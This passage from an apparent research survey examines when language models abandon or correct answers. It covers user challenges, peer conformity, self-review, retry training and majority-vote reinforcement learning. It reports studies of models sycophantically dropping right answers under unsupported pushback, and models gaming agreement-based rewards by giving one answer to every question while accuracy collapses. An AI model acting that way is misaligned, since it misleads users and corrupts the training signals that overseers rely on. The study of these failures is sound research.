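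The abandonment rate ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4%. Longer arguments had no consistent effect. Telling a model that it had written the argument in an earlier session raised the rate for every model, by 7.1 percentage points on average and by 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that models favour an answer in the context if it appears to be their own.

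The results also varied widely by subject, with the models abandoning 81% of their right answers on moral disputes and 21% on elementary mathematics. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that this is because people can argue more plausibly for several answers in the humanities than in mathematics, where an answer can be checked. They also tested how well each model's arguments persuaded each target. The model being challenged accounted for 77% of the variation in the results, and the model that wrote the argument accounted for 12%.

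All seven models ran with reasoning modes off. The study never showed a model a good argument for the right answer, so Qwen3.5-35B's low rate might reflect either good judgement or resistance to every argument. Only good judgement would help in a loop that depends on explained corrections.

### Does resisting false feedback block true feedback?

Developers want models that withstand empty challenges but still accept good corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, cited in the opening section, tests whether training models not to yield to unsupported challenges makes them worse at updating when they have good reason to. It uses four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and questions covering misconceptions, obscure facts, fact-checking and arithmetic.

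Before any extra training, the models abandoned between 17% (Qwen3-8B) and 74% (Llama-3.2-3B) of their right answers when the user proposed a wrong one. They corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers when they received a reference note with evidence. Presenting the same note as the user's own opinion lowered the correction rate by 7 to 15 percentage points.

The experimenters then trained the models on pairs of replies, rewarding the better one in each pair. Training Llama-3.1-8B to keep its right answers on fact-checking questions made it yield to unsupported challenges less often, by 33 points, but it also corrected itself in response to evidence less often, by 49 to 54 points. Three of the models showed this kind of trade-off on three of the four sets of questions. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, couldn't show the trade-off because it yielded more on all four sets after training.

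Training on both goals at once improved both in nine of 16 combinations of model and question set, but failed to do so in the other seven. On obscure facts, it reduced Llama-3.1-8B's yielding by 47 points and raised its correction rate by 13.5 to 20 points. Even training against yielding alone improved both on those questions. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* therefore shows that the conflict between the two goals is common in small models but not inevitable.

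#### A single line of trade-offs

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, make a stronger case for a conflict. They asked 23 open models each question twice, first alone and then with a scripted message saying that several peer models unanimously preferred another answer. *Resistance* is the share of right answers a model keeps when the peers are wrong, and *receptivity* is the share of wrong answers it corrects when the peers are right.

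Across five prompts designed to reduce conformity and a condition without one, higher resistance went with lower receptivity on each of three tests. A straight line explained 80% to 90% of the variation, though with only six data points per test. On a general-knowledge test, a prompt asking the model to reflect raised resistance by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. Even a prompt that Hussain and Nielbo wrote specifically to avoid favouring either side fell on the line.

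Their explanation is that a model required to answer immediately has only its own answer and the peers' claim to go on. A prompt can make the model favour one over the other, but gives it no way to determine which is right.

Losing two points of receptivity for each point of resistance sounds like a bad bargain, but the starting accuracy decides. If every right answer meets wrong peers and every wrong answer meets right ones, the reflection prompt raises accuracy when

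7.9 × a > 15.3 × (1 − a)

which holds if the model's initial accuracy a is above 66%.

Asking the model to work through the question before answering was the one method that rose above the line. It raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 on subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can derive the answer. It didn't measurably change either one on subjects that depend on recall. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects this way after seeing their results, but a rater who knew only the written rule sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. The method also didn't rise above the line on a harder science test, where the models often couldn't complete a correct derivation.

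#### Room to reason before the second answer

In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) argues that cutting replies short creates much of the apparent conflict. Four open models with up to 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions, received the message "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and wrote a reply before choosing again. Lee varied the maximum length of that reply. The table leaves out the smallest model, which Lee tested only with the short reply limit.

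| Model and test | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
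| Qwen3-4B, school science | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B, general knowledge | 256 | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B, general knowledge | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |

Longer replies raised the correction rate much more than the abandonment rate, but they didn't always improve accuracy. Even with 1,024 tokens, OLMo-2-7B lost 1.2 points on the science questions, although that loss was within the margin of error. Its accuracy started at 76.6%, just above the long-run accuracy of 74.2% that the earlier formula gives for its two rates.

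Lee also trained a small classifier on the models' internal activations to predict which wrong answers they would correct. With short replies, the same classifier helped predict which right answers they would abandon, so one general tendency to change answers may underlie both. With long replies, the classifier no longer helped predict abandonment. Directly altering Qwen3-4B's activations in a short-reply setting stopped it from abandoning right answers, but also eliminated nearly all of its corrections, which fell from 13.8% to 1.5%.

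The models gave their first answer as a single letter without reasoning, but could reason for up to 1,024 tokens before giving their second. They might have corrected as many errors after a neutral request to think the question through, so the challenge may explain little of the gain. Lee has no control condition that tests this. Tran's results also limit the claim, because removing the word "briefly" from a message that stated the right answer hardly changed how many trivia errors Qwen2.5-7B corrected (67 against 65).

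Both sides are probably right about different questions. If the model can work out the answer, a full reply lets it check the objection before keeping or dropping its answer. If it can only recall the answer, or has to respond at once, it has little basis for telling a good objection from a bad one. Greater resistance then tends to leave more of its errors uncorrected.

### Self-review

Self-review adds no outside information, but it can still help because the model uses more computation on the problem and may recognise a mistake.

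In *MatSciBench*, Zhang, Gan and colleagues (2026) tested self-review on university-level materials science problems. Five models, none of which reasons at length before answering, solved each problem, looked for faults in their solution and revised it. Across 1,025 text-only problems per model, the review turned 342 right answers wrong and 233 wrong answers right.

These counts and the final scores imply that the models abandoned about 10% of their right answers and corrected about 14% of their wrong ones. The correction rate was higher, but about two-thirds of the answers were initially right, so accuracy fell by 2.1 points. The loss was largest on the easy problems (2.6 points) and smallest on the hard ones (1.1 points), where the models had fewer right answers to abandon.

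In 70% of the spoiled answers, the review had found fault with a correct solution. Of the errors that remained after the review, 56% were the same wrong answer repeated and 28% were a different wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the models repeated those errors in fresh runs, so the 56% measures persistence, which may or may not reflect consistency. All five models did better when they could write and run Python code than when they reviewed their answers, probably because the program returned a result that the model hadn't produced itself.

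*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results and a likely reason for the difference. One test was SAT, in which the model has to assign true or false to variables so that a logical formula holds. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 76% to 94% after reviewing its answers, and Mistral Large from 35% to 65%.

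The next table converts their counts into correction and abandonment rates for SAT and for multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The Gemini Pro row shows Gemini 3 Pro on SAT and Gemini 2.5 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam.

| Model | SAT: wrong answers corrected | SAT: right answers abandoned | Exam: wrong answers corrected | Exam: right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
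| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 0.5% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 0.7% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

On SAT, the models changed wrong answers and kept right ones. On the exam, four of the five abandoned more than half of their right answers. Their accuracy still rose by 2.5 to 7 points, because only 10% to 17% of their first answers were right, so they had few right answers to lose. Gains like these don't show that a model can find its own mistakes. Random switching accounted for a smaller gain on the same exam, according to He and colleagues.

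Stav and colleagues also asked two language models to rate about 23 kinds of reasoning task by how easily a solver can check an answer.

Tasks with higher ratings gained more from self-review, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the rating and the average gain. Materials science problems would probably rate low, since checking a solution there takes nearly as much knowledge as writing one.

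## How training makes answers more or less repetitive

Training changes a model's parameters, whereas challenges and self-review change only its context. Some kinds of training make the model much more likely to repeat its answers.

### How rewarding right answers narrows the distribution

Developers often train models on maths and coding with reinforcement learning, in which a program checks each answer. One round works like this:

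1. The model draws a group of answers to a question, for instance 16.
2. The program gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0.
3. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. The software adjusts the parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

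Suppose a model gives the right answer, "12", 60% of the time, "14" 25% of the time and "9" 15% of the time. If each round of training doubles the odds of the right answer, its share rises to 75%, 86%, 92% and then 96%. The entropy of the model's answers falls from 1.35 bits to 0.28.

On this question, training removes only wrong answers. The harm occurs on questions the model usually gets wrong. If each sampled answer has a 1% chance of being right, about 85% of groups of 16 samples contain no right answer. Every answer in such a group has an advantage of zero, so the question adds nothing to the update. The model's answers to it still change, because updates from other questions change the same parameters. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) estimate in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that, at practical batch sizes, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the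 model's output on it. If training on easy questions makes the model favour its leading answer more strongly in general, the model will also do so on hard questions, where that answer is wrong.

Training can raise first-try accuracy while making later tries less useful. If training raises a model's success rate from 50% to 90% on half of the questions and lowers it from 10% to 2% on the rest, first-try accuracy rises from 30% to 46%, but pass@10 falls from 83% to 59%.

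Liu and colleagues, whose entropy bound appeared in the section on retries, looked for this loss of variety in conversations where the user only asks the model to try again. They compared public models before and after reinforcement learning and measured the share of answers that were new to the conversation.

| Training algorithm | Parameters | New answers before training | New answers after training |
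|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 32 billion | 78.0% | 65.7% |
| PPO | 7 billion | 57.6% | 51.7% |
| Dr. GRPO | 1.5 billion | 38.0% | 15.4% |
| GRPO | 0.5 billion | 34.0% | 24.3% |

The share fell in each case. Different teams trained these models on different data, so the table doesn't show which algorithm narrows answers most.

Liu and colleagues also trained their own model, rewarding only single answers. When it failed a question five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer all five times in nearly 70% of cases. These figures measure persistence, because the model could see its earlier answers. Models also copy from their context before such training, so copying alone doesn't explain the drop in the table, though training may have strengthened the tendency to copy.

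### Training on "try again"

The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose is to put the retries into the training. After a wrong answer, the software adds a message such as "Try again" and keeps the whole history in the context. The conversation ends at the first right answer or at a turn limit, usually five. Apart from a small deduction for badly formatted replies, the reward is

R = γⁿ − λ(1 − E/T)

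where n is the turn on which the model gets the right answer, E is the number of different answers it gave and T is the number of turns. If the model never gets the right answer, the first term is zero.

The first term is the *reward decay*. With γ = 0.5, a right answer gets a reward of 0.5 on the first turn and 0.125 on the third. The second term is the *repetition penalty*, weighted by λ. A model that answers "14", "14", "12" loses λ/3, while one that answers "14", "9", "12" loses nothing.

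During training, the share of non-repeated answers rose from 80% to over 90%. The reward decay reduced the number of attempts by about 10% without lowering the success rate. Within five attempts, the model solved up to 14% more problems than a model trained on single answers.

In the 14% comparison, the model trained on retries saw its failed answers and the feedback, while the other model made five independent attempts. When Liu and colleagues gave both models five turns with feedback, the best result after training on retries was a little more than 6% higher in relative terms.

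Their MMLU results show repetition more clearly, because a model that fails a four-option question five times must have repeated a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-3B succeeded on 75.2% of questions before training, 66.8% after single-answer training on maths and 85.2% after training on retries. A 1.5-billion-parameter model also did worse after single-answer training, but three other models improved.

#### Two other experiments

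Chung, Du and Fu tried a similar method on a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model in *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (March 2025). They set the number of permitted attempts at random, from one to five, and told the model how many it had left. A correct answer earned the full reward on any attempt.

Averaged over five maths tests, a second attempt raised the accuracy of the model trained on retries from 45.6% to 52.5%. A model trained on single answers went from 42.3% to 43.2%. The model trained on retries therefore corrected about 13% of its errors on the second attempt, compared with about 2% for the model trained on single answers. Two more attempts added only 1.3 points for the model trained on retries.

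Seven months later, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and scored every model on both eight turns with feedback and eight independent attempts. Training on retries gave no clear advantage when models were tested with feedback. It also lowered the score for independent attempts when late success earned the full reward, but most of that loss disappeared when the reward shrank with each turn.

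| | Chung and colleagues | Liu, Wang and colleagues | Liu, Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Training problems | 8,000 maths problems | Competition-style maths | School maths |
| Reward for late success | Full | Halves each turn | Full in two versions, reduced in a third |
| How they scored the single-answer model | Successive attempts with feedback | Independent attempts for the 14% figure, with feedback for the 6% | Both ways |
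| Benefit of training on retries | Large on the second attempt | Moderate | Little or none |

The choice of problems explains part of the disagreement. School maths leaves few errors to correct, so even in the earlier Liu paper, the two training methods differed by only 2.3 points on GSM8K (95.3% against 93.0%).

Temperature also matters. Liu, Song and colleagues tested at temperature 0, where eight independent attempts are probably nearly identical. If so, their single-answer model gained almost nothing from seven rounds of feedback, which is the repetition that the earlier paper describes. The models trained on retries with full reward for late success started lower than the single-answer model and finished about level with it, so they must have corrected more of their first errors.

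Chung and colleagues also gave full reward for success on a later attempt, but this did not lower average first-try accuracy (45.4%, against 43.5% for the single-answer model). This may be because the random limit sometimes allowed the model only one attempt. The evidence is thin, however, because the single-answer model did better on two of the five tests, and the 6.7-point difference on AIME amounts to two problems.

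In all three experiments, the model received an objection only when its answer was wrong, so none tested how it responds when a user challenges a right answer. Training of this kind might make the model more likely to abandon right answers as well as correct wrong ones.

### When the majority answer earns the reward

The methods described so far need an answer key. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replace it with a vote. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, draws 64 answers to each question, treats the most common one as correct and rewards the answers that match it, so consistency is the training signal.

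Suppose a model is asked two questions, each with two possible answers. It gets the first right 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time. For each question, every round of training doubles the odds of the answer the model gives more often.

| Rounds | Agreement on both questions | Right answers, first question | Right answers, second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 25% |
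| 2 | 86% | 86% | 14% |
| 4 | 96% | 96% | 4% |

Agreement rises in the same way on both questions, so the model's own answers don't show which majority was right. If 70 of 100 questions are like the first and 30 are like the second, accuracy rises from 54% towards 70%, the accuracy of always choosing the answer the original model gives most often.

As with voting without training, drawing more answers doesn't help when the model's most likely answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that larger samples remove only the errors caused by chance in small ones. Their training method, which makes smaller changes to the model when the vote is close, also addresses only those errors.

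#### Why it often works anyway

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on the unlabelled test questions raised its score from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but lowered it by 1.4 points on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. The trained model's MATH-500 score is well above the 66.4% from a vote among 64 answers from the original model. The two-question example can't explain this gap, because it treats each question separately.

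Zuo and colleagues' explanation is that rewards can be correct even when the majority answer is wrong. At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was right on only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them didn't match the wrong majority answer, so they correctly received a reward of zero. By this reasoning, the method works better with a model whose errors vary than with one that makes the same error every time.

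But the 92% is only about five points better than a program that gave every answer a zero, which would be correct about 87% of the time because first-try accuracy was 12.9%. And when the majority answer is wrong, the rare right answer also gets a zero, so training still favours the wrong answer over the right one.

Wilson and colleagues offer a better explanation. For five models with up to 8 billion parameters, they calculated the parameter changes that majority rewards and true rewards would produce from the same answers. After correcting for sampling noise, they found that the two average changes pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error. The errors from wrong majorities point in unrelated directions on different questions and largely cancel out, while the useful changes share a direction and add up. Quadrupling the number of questions in a batch therefore quadruples the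 useful change but only roughly doubles the combined error.

In the first batch for Qwen3-4B, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. The researchers estimate that the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them. In those cases, the effect of the other questions in the batch outweighed that of the wrong label.

Wilson and colleagues then found that the update kept its direction when they flipped up to 30% of the true rewards at random, but not when they flipped the same share by a rule that favoured short wrong answers over long right ones. The harm from consistent errors therefore depends on whether they share a pattern across questions, as widespread misconceptions might. Training on true rewards still gave better results by the end, so the two methods are not equivalent over a whole run.

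### When training on agreement collapses

One kind of error is easy to share across all questions. A model can get perfect agreement by giving the same answer to everything.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports this in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On two sets of maths problems, training on majority answers reached the same peak accuracy as training on correct answers. On a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question.

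In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer "1" to almost every question. Its training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of questions whose correct answer is 1. Its answers would have agreed almost perfectly across repeated samples.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested rewards based on the model's own outputs, including its confidence, and found that accuracy rose and then fell with every one. The timing depended mainly on how well the model's confidence matched its correctness before training. The paper suggests using the number of training steps before collapse to quickly estimate how much a model would gain from training with an answer key.

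Training on a small set of questions is safer than training on a large one. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it soon gave one answer to each problem and then stopped changing, because the answers in a group all have an advantage of zero once they match. Accuracy stayed high, but any wrong majority answers also remained. A large set keeps supplying new questions on which the model can increase its reward by giving more uniform answers.

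#### Ways to delay or prevent it

Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small labelled set. Holding out 1% of the problems was enough to find the peak.
- They took the majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy, which suggests that the damage came from letting the model keep rewriting its own labels.
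- They trained only on the third of the problems with the highest initial agreement. The model kept improving through three passes over the data, with results comparable to training with true answers on the full set.

The last remedy uses agreement as a filter, so it lets through every self-consistent error. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes a related filter that rewards a majority only when it meets strict criteria. The filter also marks some answers as wrong, so the model can rule out options without settling on one too early.

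Another approach rewards the model for variety. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) adds a bonus for rare answers and calculates how large it must be. In the paper's simplified model, with groups of G answers, the bonus's weight must exceed 1/ln(G − 1), or about 0.37 for groups of 16. The popular GRPO algorithm divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, and a bonus added after that step must be two to three times as large.

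On MATH-500, a large enough bonus prevented collapse and raised pass@32, but it lowered first-try accuracy compared with the same training without it. Hwang and Hwang prove that a bonus that treats all answers alike can't change which answers are more likely than others. It therefore can't correct a wrong majority answer, though it can keep the right answer available for a later retry or a checker to find.

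### What outside data adds

Correcting a wrong majority answer requires information beyond the model's own sampled answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check answers, which can overturn a common wrong answer before training rewards it. *TraPO* (2025) adds labelled questions to the training and nearly matches the results of fully labelled training with 10% of the labels.

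Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows mathematically why a small amount of outside data can be enough in a simpler kind of loop. Here the model learns to imitate a mixture of real data and its own previous output, with no rewards. If λ is the share of its own output, P\* the distribution of answers in the real data and Pₜ the model's distribution after t rounds, then

Pₜ − P\* = λᵗ(P₀ − P\*)

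Each round multiplies the gap by λ. With 10% real data, 35% of the gap remains after 10 rounds and 0.5% after 50. With no real data, λ is 1 and the model stays where it started.

Suppose the right answer makes up 90% of the real data but only 40% of the model's answers. If each round of training uses 10% real data and 90% model answers, the right answer's share of the model's answers rises to 45%, 49.5% and then 54%, so it becomes the majority answer in the third round.

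Keeping all the old data makes this much slower. If every round adds a batch as large as the original pool, and 10% of each batch is real, about half of the gap remains after 1,000 rounds. The model still converges on the real data, but each new batch has little effect because old output makes up so much of the pool.

Hardt's result doesn't apply directly to majority rewards, because a model rewarded for agreement moves towards its leading answer, while one that imitates its own output doesn't change. Suppose the vote is first applied to the model's own share of the mixture, again doubling the odds of the majority answer. With 10% real data, the right answer now falls from 40% to about 18% and stays there. It takes about 30% real data to make the right answer the majority.

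That threshold applies to a question in isolation, with real data about that question. *TraPO* works with fewer labels, probably because labelled questions also improve the answers to unlabelled ones, as in the batches that Wilson and colleagues studied.
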